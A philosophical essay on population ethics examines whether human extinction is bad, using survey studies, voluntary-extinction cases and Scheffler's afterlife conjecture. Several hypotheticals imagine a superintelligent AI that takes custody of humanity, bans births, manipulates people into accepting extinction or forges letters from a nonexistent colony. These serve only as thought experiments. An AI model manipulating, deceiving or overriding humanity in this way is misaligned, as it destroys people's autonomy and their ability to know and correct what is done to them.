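In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people judge extinction differently when it comes through sterilisation. They adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 percent to make recovery more plausible.

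As expected, most people ranked no catastrophe best and 100 percent worst. Only these participants went on to the main question, whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. Choosing the step from 80 to 100 percent suggests that a person regards extinction as uniquely bad, since that step adds fewer victims but ends humanity.

Other participants were randomly assigned to one of four different versions. In the first, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. In the second, it killed zebras. In the third, it still killed people, but participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from an 80 percent loss and have a long future. In the fourth, survivors of the 80 percent catastrophe eventually restored the population to its original size,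 and humanity had a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| What participants read about | UK public: share choosing the step from 80% to 100% | US public: share choosing the step from 80% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 23.47% (50 of 213) | 18.75% (27 of 144) |
| People sterilised | 46.63% (97 of 208) | 28.75% (44 of 153) |
| Zebras killed | 44.34% (98 of 221) | 34.59% (55 of 159) |
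| People killed, with a prompt about the long term | 50.25% (97 of 193) | 39.45% (58 of 147) |
| People killed, with a very long and good future for any survivors | 76.74% (165 of 215) | 66.88% (105 of 157) |

In Britain, sterilisation doubled the share of participants who found the last step greater. The American increase was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues think that when a catastrophe kills people, participants concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Sterilisation involves less immediate harm, so participants think more about the end of humanity.

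Describing a very good future had the largest effect. Among Oxford students, it raised the share who chose the last step from 37 to 77 percent. Among people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, it raised the share only from 86 to 95 percent.

We can't safely infer that the people who chose the last step believe in impersonal value, or that the rest are presentists. A presentist could choose the last step in the sterilisation version for the sake of people now alive. If a fifth of the population can still have children, a sterile couple may be able to adopt, and younger people will be there to care for them when they are old. Sterilising the remaining fifth takes both away from everyone.

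Someone who holds the total view could just as consistently choose the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. Schubert and colleagues didn't tell participants in the sterilisation version whether the population would recover. If it stayed at a fifth of its size permanently, the first 80 percent of sterilisations would prevent four times as many future lives as the last 20 percent. The study addressed recovery only in the two versions that mentioned the long-term future, and in both the catastrophe killed people. It had no version that combined sterilisation with a description of the future humanity would lose, which would have been closest to the custody.

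A presentist also ranks universal sterilisation last, because it goes against the wishes of more living people than sterilising 80 percent does, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between the theories either.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more simply whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. Among 185 Americans in 2022, 68.6 percent called it bad, 6.5 percent good and 24.9 percent neither. The corresponding figures were 69.9, 9.1 and 21.0 percent among 143 people in China in 2023, and 66.1, 6.8 and 27.1 percent in a second American survey of 251 people in 2024.

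Coleman and colleagues also asked the Americans in the 2022 survey to rate the strength of possible reasons for calling extinction bad. The highest-rated reasons were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Presentists can easily accept the reason about pain, but they can accept the loss of progress only so far as it matters to people now alive. The duty to future generations is harder for them to accept, though it is ambiguous, since a duty to protect the people who will be born need not include a duty to ensure that anyone is born.

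Americans in the 2024 survey thought extinction was worse if it was painful, but on average they thought even painless extinction was bad. This doesn't show that they valued future lives, because painless killing deprives people of the years they had left, a loss that presentists count in full. In any case, most participants had been imagining a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive.

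Neither team asked anyone to compare the custody with an ordinary future. A direct test could compare the ordinary future, the custody, and the painless killing of everyone today. Researchers would tell participants that people in the custody live out good lives and that humanity would otherwise last for millions of years, then ask whether the custody is closer in value to the ordinary future or to the killing. The answers would separate presentists who accept a value of L near 10 percent from believers in the total view.

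## A version everyone chooses: voluntary extinction

After the sterilising virus case, Beckstead turns to Voluntary Extinction, in which everyone agrees to have no children. The decision upsets and harms nobody, and it leaves everyone a little better off. Beckstead credits the philosopher Larry Temkin, who supervised his dissertation, with the point that this would still be bad, whatever the people alive gained from it.

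People in the custody lost an assumed 10 percent of their remaining welfare, but in Voluntary Extinction they gain welfare. Presentists, who could call the custody and the virus modest losses, therefore have to call this outcome an improvement. If people gain 5 percent, presentists must rate it at 105 percent of the ordinary future. On the total view, it is worth 27 percent of the ordinary future if births would have continued for another century, and 7 millionths if Sagan's 500 trillion people were still to come.

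The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a similar bargain, in which a pill gives all existing people the best lives they can have but makes them infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns welfare levels to the outcomes. Existing people have a welfare of 10 if they all take the pill, and 8 if enough of them refuse it for humanity to continue. If humanity continues, many more people are born later, also with a welfare of 10.

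Parfit (2017) opens *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* with a case in which the benefit is far larger. People discover a way to live for a thousand years that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly.

Living to a thousand could change the result even on the total view. If everyone now alive reached that age, they would have about 8 trillion years of life left between them instead of 332 billion. That is more than the ordinary future contains if births continue for one more century. The ordinary future contains more only if births continue at today's rate for more than about 800 years.

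Parfit describes two kinds of people who would see nothing bad or wrong in the choice. Pessimists think that having children inflicts suffering on those children. He found this view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thought our successors could prevent most suffering. Optimists think most lives are worth living, but accept that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one (the Narrow Telic Principle), and that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one (the Narrow Deontic Principle).

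### The reductio in steps

The objection to presentism runs as follows.

1. If presentism is true, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone alive at the time of the choice.
2. Voluntary Extinction is worse for nobody alive at the time of the choice.
3. So, if presentism is true, Voluntary Extinction is not worse than the ordinary future.
4. Voluntary Extinction is much worse than the ordinary future.
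5. So presentism is false.

The argument is valid, and step 1 only spells out what presentism says. Critics accept step 4 and give up presentism. Most defenders keep presentism, or something close to it, and deny step 4. A defender can also deny step 2, but because Beckstead stipulates that nobody is worse off, they would have to argue that people could not really be as he describes them. The same steps also work against necessitarianism, because every later birth depends on the decision.

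Step 3 concludes only that Voluntary Extinction is "not worse" than the ordinary future, which is weaker than it could be. Under the second half of the principle that Beckstead attacks, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Anyone who accepts that half has to say that Voluntary Extinction is better than the ordinary future.

Philosophers have endorsed step 4 for well over a century. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw no crime in one person's celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek 2019, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*). Temkin (2008), in *Is living longer living better?*, considers a choice much like Parfit's and concludes that we should favour ongoing reproduction over immortality. Parfit thought it would probably be "very much worse" if there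 were no future people, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years.

Sidgwick's verdict follows from a theory that presentists already reject, so it gives them no new reason to change their minds. The reductio works only if step 4 convinces people who have not yet chosen a theory. Parfit conceded that the narrow principles are not obviously mistaken, because it is natural to wonder how an outcome can be bad when nobody is worse off in it. His main argument against them is about choosing which child to conceive, not about extinction.

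Step 4 is also not a claim about wrongdoing. Parfit discusses the philosopher David Boonin, who rejects the telic principle but keeps the deontic one. Boonin compares such cases to failing to send a small sum that would save a distant child. It would be better to send the money, but most people don't think it is wrong to keep it. On this view, a generation that chose to be the last could make things go much worse without doing anything wrong.

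Parfit answers Boonin with his own principle that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some other act would be worse for no one, violate no one's rights and have no other moral flaw. Voluntary Extinction isn't wrong under this principle, because having children would leave everyone a little worse off. In the thousand-year case, most people would have to give up more than nine centuries of life. So a reader who is sure that the last generation did nothing wrong can still accept step 4.

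### Why some philosophers see no loss

The classic defence of the other side is Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson argues that a utilitarian duty is always a duty on someone's account, so it must be possible to say whose happiness is at stake. In his example, the king of an imaginary country called Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. A city of extremely happy Martians will become part of Fervia, which will raise the average without making any existing Fervian happier. Narveson thinks a couple make the same mistake if they claim that having a happy child would increase the general happiness. Nobody else is happier, and being born doesn't make the child happier, because the child has no earlier state to compare with.

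Narveson takes the utilitarian principle to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. People can break this duty only if there is someone whose happiness they neglect. Similarly, we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make as many promises as possible. On the last page, he concludes that a universe containing people would not be morally better than one without them, at least on utilitarian grounds. He regards a preference for the populated universe as a matter of taste. The only case he can think of in which there might be a duty to have children is when the existing population would suffer if it did not grow. Voluntary Extinction excludes this case by stipulation.

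Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, reaches the same conclusion from other theories, arguing that people who do not exist cannot join a social contract and have no rights that could limit what people do today. In a later retrospective, Narveson writes that people should by and large have children or not, as it suits them.

The Fervian example supports Narveson less than it seems to, because a birth creates happiness, while Fervia only annexed a city of Martians who were already happy. Believers in the total view claim that a new child's own happiness is worth having, not that the birth makes existing people happier. The example doesn't address their claim. The promise analogy has a similar weakness, because it assumes that happiness, like a kept promise, matters only once there is someone to whom it is owed.

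Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, to defend a similar conclusion. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only on their own behalf, so they cannot appeal to impersonal value. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad, and she asks whether it would be, and why.

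Her main argument, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote at length, is about a principle that allows people not to create some possible person. That person could object to the principle only if it burdened them, but if everyone follows it, they never exist and so bear no burden. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. On her view, causing extinction can still be wrong if it kills people early, distresses them or harms them in some other way against their will. None of that happens in Voluntary Extinction, so nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

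Beard and Kaczmarek reply that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. They argue that because interests include benefits as well as burdens, someone who would be glad to be alive has a reason to reject a principle on which they are never born. Finneron-Burns had objected that if everyone who is never born has a complaint, even everyday activities would be wrong, since they prevent certain people from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims need not be equivalent to those of existing people.

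If the reply works, it affects the two main cases differently. Scanlon's theory compares individuals' objections one at a time and does not add them up. In Voluntary Extinction, an existing person would give up only a slight benefit by having a child, while the child would gain a whole life. The child's claim could therefore be stronger even if it were heavily discounted. In Parfit's case, an existing person would give up more than 900 years so that someone else could live for perhaps 74. A contractualist who counted possible people's objections might therefore condemn the choice in Voluntary Extinction but permit the one in Parfit's case, however many people went unborn.

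Parfit's essay offers a way to accept step 4 while still explaining the loss by its effects on people. Under his Wide Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is worse in one way if it benefits people less than the alternative would have. Voluntary Extinction benefits far fewer people than the ordinary future, so it is worse in that way, though it is worse for nobody in the narrow sense. Jeff McMahan, who edited Parfit's essay for publication, also thinks that the people who never exist matter for their own sakes, not merely for what they would add to a total. The reductio therefore doesn't refute wide person-affecting views or prove that the missing value is impersonal.

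Roberts agrees with McMahan about the moral status of possible people, and goes further by accepting that existence can be better for a person than non-existence. She still denies that extinction is worse, because she holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. A child who is never born loses something, but that loss doesn't count against the childless world. On her view, people are free not to have children, but those who become parents must choose what is better for the children they have.

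Beckstead asks why the absence of a victim should matter more than the absence of a beneficiary. Roberts finds nothing wrong if the happy child is never born, because nobody exists to complain. But if the child is born, someone can say "I had a good life", and this seems just as relevant to how good the outcome is. Roberts calls the distinction between the two kinds of loss highly intuitive, and it fits what most people believe about having children. It is less persuasive when applied to the end of humanity, because whether that would be bad is the question in dispute.

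### Consent obtained by a superintelligent persuader

Torres describes a version of voluntary extinction in which a superintelligent AI with extraordinary powers of social manipulation convinces everyone that birth is always a net harm, a position the philosopher David Benatar defends. People stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably not object if the arguments were genuinely good and nobody was coerced. Further-loss theorists would still call the result a tragedy.

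It matters whether the AI persuades people by argument or by manipulation. One test is whether it could have persuaded the same people of the opposite. If it could just as easily have talked them into having six children each, their agreement shows only which conclusion the AI preferred. If it succeeded because the arguments are sound, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is true. People would find it hard to tell which had happened, since the AI argues better than anyone who might check its reasoning. It could even manipulate them without lying, by leaving out the best counterarguments.

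Suppose the AI did manipulate them. This wrongs them, but presentists can count it against the outcome only if it makes people's lives go worse. If only experiences affect how well a life goes, the manipulation may not make lives worse, because everyone is content. If getting what one wants matters too, the answer depends on which wants count. A woman who had hoped for children has lost something important judged by her earlier wishes, but nothing judged by the wishes the AI gave her. A presentist who objects to Torres's AI therefore needs a theory of welfare on which her earlier wishes still count after she has sincerely given them up.

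The agreement also has to include children, who are too young to consent. At about 133 million births a year, more than two billion people are under 18. Extinction is voluntary only if each of them agrees as an adult, and for several decades they could still change their minds and have children. If the AI lets them, their situation is very different from the custody. An AI that returns to persuade anyone who wavers is still preventing births.

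Even perfect consent does not affect step 4. Consent can make a loss acceptable when the person who agrees to it also bears it. But those who believe in a further loss don't think it falls on the people who agreed. They will therefore think Torres's outcome equally bad whether the persuasion was honest or dishonest, apart from the wrong done to those who were deceived.

### Whether hidden grief explains the dismay

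Presentists have another explanation for why so many people accept step 4. Beckstead asks readers to imagine that nobody minds being childless, but they may still picture silent playgrounds and lonely old people, and respond to a sadness that the case rules out. In discussing Glover's pill, Roberts notes that it is hard to imagine everyone being better off without a baby of their own or anyone else's to enjoy. She also doubts that people could get welfare from a pill, and asks whether our intuitions can handle such outlandish stipulations.

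Surveys are little help here. Even in the sterilisation version of the study by Schubert and colleagues, participants read about a catastrophe that nobody in it had chosen.

Changing the size of the benefit gives a better test. If imagined grief explains the dismay, a large enough benefit should outweigh it. Parfit offers people more than nine hundred extra years, so a reader who still finds the outcome terrible is probably not thinking about the pleasures of parenthood. If the missing generations explain the dismay, the benefit needed depends on how many people are missing. On the total view, each person now alive would need about 118 extra years to make up for the loss of another century of births, and about six million to make up for the loss of Sagan's 500 trillion people. So the size of the benefit at which a reader stops minding is a rough measure of how much the reader cares about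 the people who are never born.

The test is imperfect because few people can grasp how long six million years is, and because very long lives raise separate worries. Temkin's paper discusses Leon Kass's and Bernard Williams's doubts about immortality, and someone who shares them may dislike Parfit's outcome because the lives in it sound dreary.

An invented case avoids both problems. Suppose astronomers learn that a happy civilisation on a distant planet chose unanimously, a million years ago, to have no more children. Its last members died content, and their descendants would otherwise still be flourishing. No human project depended on them, and nobody on Earth would ever have met them. Narveson suggests that people prefer a populated universe partly because they could not live in an empty one, but that motive doesn't apply here either. Neither grief nor self-interest can easily explain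 the judgement that a great deal was lost on that planet. If someone is untroubled by this case, that is some evidence that the human version troubled them because of their attachment to their own species and its projects.

Irrelevant factors can also make extinction seem better than it is. People asked about Voluntary Extinction may say it is fine because everyone had a right to choose, but that right concerns whether anyone acted wrongly, not how good the outcome is. Others may assume that the future will be grim. Da Silva (2015) points out that extinction now would be better than a million years of lives not worth living, so anyone who expects such a future should reject step 4, whatever their view of happy lives. A fair test must stipulate that future lives would be good, just as it stipulates that nobody grieves.

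### Whether other theories do any better

A presentist can also admit that the verdict on Voluntary Extinction is hard to accept but reply that every other theory implies something equally bad. The usual example is the Repugnant Conclusion. As Parfit defines it, for any large population with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies this directly, since ten billion lives with a welfare of 100 add up to one trillion units, while two trillion lives with a welfare of 1 add up to two trillion.

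Giving up the total view isn't enough to avoid the problem. Karnofsky's dialogue compares three worlds. In the first, five billion people have lives rated 8 out of 10. In the second, their lives are rated 8.1, and there are another five billion people at 1. This seems better, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living. In the third, all ten billion are at 4.6, which seems better still, because the average is higher and the inequality is gone. So ten billion people at 4.6 must be better than five billion at 8. Repeating these two steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely above zero.

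Arrhenius and others have turned puzzles like this into impossibility theorems. Each theorem takes a few conditions that nearly everyone would want a ranking of populations to satisfy and proves that no ranking can satisfy them all. Here the conditions are that both moves are improvements, that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, and that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Rendall holds that the best reason to preserve life on Earth is that more good lives are better than fewer. He considers whether good lives might outrank any number of mediocre ones, but concludes that this does not solve the paradox.

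Presentists can block the sequence if the original five billion people are alive today, because levelling would take those people from 8.1 down to 4.6. But if everyone in the example belongs to the distant future, presentists count none of them and cannot rank the worlds. Beckstead makes this point with a choice between a future with about ten billion people living excellent lives in each generation and one with far more people whose lives are barely worth living. Both futures consist entirely of people who don't yet exist, so standard person-affecting views cannot rank them. These views do imply that people today should not make great sacrifices to bring about the crowded future, but not that it would be worse.

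Accepting step 4 also creates problems. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer objects that total utilitarianism could require enormous sacrifices from every existing person to ensure 10^40 happy people in the far future instead of 10^20. Pummer agrees that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that the happiness of possible people is a source of it. Roberts worries that anyone who considers extinction the worst possible outcome will end up permitting drastic cuts in everyone's welfare for even the smallest chance that humanity survives forever.

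These problems make the reductio less decisive. If every theory implies something unacceptable, one such implication cannot refute a theory by itself, so critics of presentism have to show that its implications are worse than those of its rivals. But the impossibility theorems don't show that all theories are equally bad, and the total view isn't the only rival. Beckstead thinks even a very small weight on future people is enough to explain what is wrong in the extinction cases, though he finds other faults with views that use such a weight.

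McMahan doubts that giving a small weight to the reason to create happy people gets people everything they want. In a passage Roberts quotes, he argues that if the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is also weaker than many people believe, and that if the reason to create one is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

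Large numbers can ease the dilemma. Suppose a year of a future person's life counts for a thousandth as much as a year of an existing person's. A new life of 73.8 years then matters as much as 27 days of good life for someone already here, which is far too little to oblige an unwilling couple to have a child. But Sagan's 500 trillion people would together count for as much as 50 trillion years of existing people's lives, about 150 times what everyone now alive has left. Roberts rejects adding lives up this way. She imagines holding a kitten that will suffer unless she helps it, and asks how many happy new kittens she would have to create to make up for abandoning it. She thinks no number would be enough, whereas this weighting implies that about a thousand would be.

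## A version whose inhabitants know they are the last generation

Beckstead stipulated that nobody in Voluntary Extinction minds being among the last people. Without that stipulation, presentists can also count as a loss the distress of knowing that nobody at all will come next, which the studies of childless people could not measure. If that knowledge would ruin most people's lives, presentists can rate the custody far below the ordinary future without giving any weight to people who are never born.

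### The infertile world

P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992) takes place in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. The infertility itself doesn't shorten anyone's life, but once people accept that it is permanent, suicides rise and listlessness sets in. An authoritarian government keeps order in Britain while other countries fall into anarchy. People are losing interest in sex, so the government, which still hopes that fertility will return, opens pornography shops. Some people lavish attention on dolls and pets. The main character, an Oxford don, still turns to books, music and wine, but they rarely give him pleasure.

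In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) uses James's novel to ask how much people's lives depend on those who will come after them. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He first imagines that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die at a normal age. That case brings in horror at the early deaths of friends and relatives, so he turns to James's infertile world, where nobody has to die early. In his "afterlife conjecture", people there would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

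Cancer research would suffer badly, since a cure may be decades away and would then have few patients left to help. Composers and scholars would lose their future audiences, and people who keep up a tradition would know it was about to end. More tentatively, Scheffler suggests that even a novel or a good meal might lose some of its appeal, because people may think of a good life as part of a chain of generations. He exempts relief from severe pain and, with some hesitation, friendship. The philosopher Ernest Partridge, quoted in Trisel (2004), had earlier made a similar claim that without the idea of posterity, our lives would be "confined, empty, bleak, pointless, and morally impoverished".

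Scheffler also draws a lesson about egoism. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and people don't regard this as a catastrophe. They would regard the infertile world as one, though it adds only that nobody new will be born. He concludes that in one respect the existence of unknown future people matters more to us than our own survival. He means that people can go on valuing things while knowing they will die, but could not do so nearly as well if nobody came after them. He doesn't claim that people would work harder for posterity than for themselves.

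Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that the comparison is fallacious. Suppose someone crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both fruits is worth 110, either one alone is worth 100, and neither is worth 0. If the apples are lost first, their loss reduces the value by 10 and the later loss of the oranges reduces it by 100. This doesn't make oranges more valuable, since the figures reverse if the oranges are lost first. People may likewise accept their own deaths calmly because others will follow, and might accept having no successors if they could live on indefinitely. The people in James's novel have neither successors nor indefinite lives, and the same is true of people in the custody. In Parfit's thousand-year case, the last generation gets very long lives in exchange for having no successors. The conjecture is therefore more worrying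 for the custody than for Parfit's case.

Mark Johnston raises another problem in *Death and the Afterlife*, a Boston Review essay on the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures. People need oxygen for everything they care about, but it would be odd to say that oxygen matters more to them than their children do. They could need future people in the same way. Johnston also reports that two of Scheffler's commentators, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, think the infertile world shows that people have self-regarding reasons to want successors, not that they are less selfish than they seem.

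This correction suits presentists, because if living people need successors in order to live well, the end of births harms living people. Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, recommends that climate activists use a similar argument. It is hard to say how a ruined planet harms future people who would not otherwise have existed, but activists can point to how much people alive today have at stake in humanity's survival.

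### Whether present lives would keep their value

Wolf doubts the loss would last. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepts that news of the approaching end would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". She and Scheffler disagree about a boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death, but Wolf thinks he should do his homework even then.

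In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman supports Wolf with the case of Alice, a sculptor carving a block of ice for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it or talk about it afterwards. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see her work and enjoy it just as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value it less.

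Timmerman accepts that cancer research, unlike Alice's work, would lose much of its value. But people could take up other projects that make their lives as good as they had expected. Most jobs already serve people who exist. Infertility would create new work, such as comforting the despairing, and free people from sacrifices they now make for posterity. Above all, people could still fight poverty, since more than 80 percent of people live on less than $10 a day. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that value and meaning might survive in both of Scheffler's scenarios.

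Timmerman's argument is weaker when applied to the custody. The AI already gives everyone enough food and medicine, so a cancer researcher can't find a new purpose in saving children from hunger. If machines also do most other useful work better than people, few projects remain where a person's help makes a difference. Timmerman also grants that such projects would become fewer as the population shrank. The remaining pursuits, including art, learning, and the kinds of help that people want from another person, are closer to Wolf's list. They may be enough for a good life, but they are less than Timmerman offers the researcher.

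Wolf and Timmerman discuss how people ought to react, but a presentist needs to know how they would react. A presentist counts the suffering from despair in full, even if the despair is a mistake. Scheffler also separates these questions. His conjecture directly supports only the claim that things would matter less to people if they stopped believing in successors, not that the things would really be less valuable. He is unsure whether some intellectual work would lose its value. His example is a historian who loses faith in a planned study of Bulgarian military history. The historian may be mistaken, or may have discovered that the study's value always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

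### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. A test would have to convince people that they were the last generation and follow them for years. Asking people to imagine it is easier, but Johnston warns that people's predictions of how they would react to such cases are likely to differ from their actual reactions.

In a study by the psychologist Uri Lifshin, described by PsyPost, people who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to end-of-the-world scenarios than people who did not. Lifshin suggests that such scenarios are less threatening to people who expect to live on anyway. This fits Hiller's idea that one's own survival can substitute for having successors, but the study measured how people received a prediction, not whether they would stop enjoying their work. Schubert and colleagues found in a preliminary study that most people judge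 extinction to be very bad and want governments to spend money on preventing it, but this doesn't show how much worse people's own lives would be if they belonged to the last generation.

A novel can't settle the matter either. Hiller points out that part of the breakdown in James's book comes from people hoarding because they know no younger generation will look after them. In the film, a child is born at the end, but the factions go on fighting. The misery in both could therefore come largely from fear and disorder.

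### What a caretaker could put right

Sixty-five years after the last birth, nobody is younger than sixty-five, and without machines, as in Beckstead's virus case, the old have to look after one another. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar considers reducing this hardship through a phased extinction, in which people go on having some children for a while so that the population shrinks gradually and fewer people bear the hardship of being last. But he believes that being born harms every additional child. He does not think the later absence of humans would itself be bad.

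An AI that provides care removes most of the reason for phasing, and people who trust it don't need to hoard. It can also help as people have fewer and fewer others around them. If one in a thousand of the 133 million babies born in the last year before the takeover lives to 105, about 133,000 of them will still be alive at that age, scattered across the world. The AI could bring them together in a few towns and translate for them.

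But it can't give the last survivor a human companion. The final survivors are the most haunting part of the story, but they hardly affect a presentist's total. If a million people each lost ten years of good life to loneliness, that would be 10 million years out of 332 billion, or 0.003 percent. A presentist who gives extra weight to the worst off would count it for more. The dread that billions of younger people feel in advance could matter far more than the loneliness.

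Scheffler anticipates the objection that people would fear infertility only because nobody would care for them in old age. He imagines well-programmed caregiver robots and finds it "incredible" that they would let people face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. The robots would solve the practical problem, but the cancer researcher would still have no future patients. The AI could finish the research, store every book and stage plays in empty theatres, but nobody would be there to benefit. Scheffler thinks the future existence of nonhuman persons might offer some consolation, but the custody offers little of it because its machines have no welfare of their own.

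### How much of the badness presentists can explain

If knowing they are the last, together with the other losses, halved people's remaining welfare, presentists would rate the custody at 50 percent of the ordinary future instead of 90. It would no longer be nearly as good as that future, and explaining why would not require impersonal value.

A loss of that size is possible but large. If people now rate their lives at 7 out of 10, losing half their welfare means a permanent fall of 3.5 points if a life rated 0 is neutral, or 1.5 points if the neutral point is 4. The gap in wellbeing after failed fertility treatment was about 0.64 points on the same scale. Everyone, including people who never wanted children, would have to suffer a loss two to six times as large for the rest of their lives. If despair made the rest of people's lives bad on balance, presentism would even rank painless extinction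 above the custody, but the basic case rules this out by stipulating that lives remain good on balance.

The explanation also depends on when births stop. Scheffler concedes that people are generally untroubled by the thought of humanity ending in the very distant future. Johnston suggests that each person may need humanity to last only a few generations after their own death. If the AI allowed births for another two centuries before banning them, everyone alive today would die with successors, and their research and traditions would outlast them for a time. If Johnston is right, they would lose very little, so presentists would have to rate this outcome almost as good as the ordinary future. Yet if Sagan's 500 trillion people would otherwise have lived, it would contain less than 0.005 percent of the ordinary future's years of life. Someone who finds the later ban almost as bad as the immediate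 one can't be thinking mainly of the despair of people now alive.

Timmerman accepts a reason for dismay that presentists can't accept. Most people reasonably expect life on Earth to go on for hundreds of millions of years and to be good overall. If they learn that it won't, they find out that the world contains much less good than they thought, and they can regret this even if it makes nobody's life worse. Scheffler finds it implausible that people's reactions rest on some great impersonal value of human existence, and instead explains them by what living people care about.

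### Children who exist only in the AI's reports

A hypothetical variant separates what people believe from what is true. The AI bans births on Earth but tells everyone it is raising children from frozen embryos on a distant planet, where they have founded a thriving society. It forges letters, films and novels from the colonists. Nobody can visit, and nobody ever discovers that the planet is empty. People on Earth still miss having children of their own, but they believe that humanity will continue.

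If only experiences affect how well a life goes, the lie removes all the harm that came from knowing. The custody's value returns from 50 percent of the ordinary future's to 90 percent. A presentist who holds this theory of welfare has to say that the AI greatly improved the outcome by forging letters. On the total view, with a century of births at stake, the value rises only from 13 to 23 percent, and with Sagan's numbers the custody remains almost worthless by comparison.

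In a similar case from Scheffler, an all-powerful being offers people who have lost interest in life either a real future for humanity or a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. He expects they would not regard these as equally good, because the drug would only make their activities seem worth caring about. *After the Meteor Strike*, a London Review of Books essay on Scheffler's book, makes the related point that people want their partners to be faithful, not merely good at hiding affairs.

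Presentists can accommodate this if, as in the virus case, they count people's unfulfilled wish for humanity to continue. But it is hard to decide which desires count. In an example of Parfit's, you meet a seriously ill stranger on a train and hope the stranger will be cured. If the stranger recovers years later without your knowledge, it seems odd to say that your life has gone better. A general wish for humanity to continue may likewise be too remote from a person's own life to affect how well that life goes.

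A narrower theory counts only people's own projects. A doctor might spend thirty years developing a treatment for a childhood disease that she believes is common in the colony, and receive grateful letters that were all written by the AI. On this theory, her life has gone badly in an important way. The deception protects her feelings, but perhaps her life has gone worse than if she had known the truth, because she could then have given up the research for the kind of substitute project that Timmerman recommends, such as teaching her neighbours to sing. Her neighbour who ran a café and enjoyed it loses little. How far the deceived custody falls below 90 percent depends on how many people are like the doctor.

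In the reverse case, the colony is real and flourishing, but the AI hides it, so people on Earth live out their lives believing they are the last humans. If only experiences count, presentists must rank this below the version with the forged letters, at 50 percent against 90, even though humanity survives here. Many people on Earth would presumably choose the real colony for the sake of its inhabitants, even knowing that they would forget the choice and die in despair. A presentist who counts all desires can agree with them, but only because the people on Earth care about the colony. If they stopped caring, the empty planet would be just as good as a real colony of a thousand or a trillion people.

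## A version that allows births but only into miserable lives

The hidden colony could also be a terrible place. Suppose the AI stops people on Earth from having children, as before, but grows children from stored human cells on a distant planet. The children are in severe pain from birth to death. For a century, 133 million are born each year, and each lives for the usual 73.8 years. Nobody on Earth ever learns about them, so people there believe they are the last generation, and their lives go exactly as they would in the childless custody.

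This constructed case is like the childless custody, except that the AI creates bad lives as well as preventing good ones. Presentists must rank the two outcomes equally, because they count only the 8.3 billion people alive at the takeover, who fare equally well in both. Necessitarians agree, since the children exist only if the AI decides to create them. On both theories, this case is 90 percent as good as the ordinary future.

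The nearest published case is "future bliss or hell", from Arrhenius's *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* (2015). We can fill the future either with people who have excellent lives or with the same number of different people who have hellish ones. The choice doesn't affect anyone now alive. Suppose an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, and existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Then the blissful future is no better than the hellish one. Arrhenius thinks this conclusion is clearly wrong, so at least one of the two claims must be false.

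### Why the mirror case is harder to accept

Presentists can answer the objection that the childless custody lacks future generations by asking who is worse off without them. That reply loses its force when 13.3 billion people spend their lives in pain. Their lives are bad for them, which seems enough to make the outcome bad, even if presentists use Broome's argument to deny that these people are worse off than if the AI had never created them.

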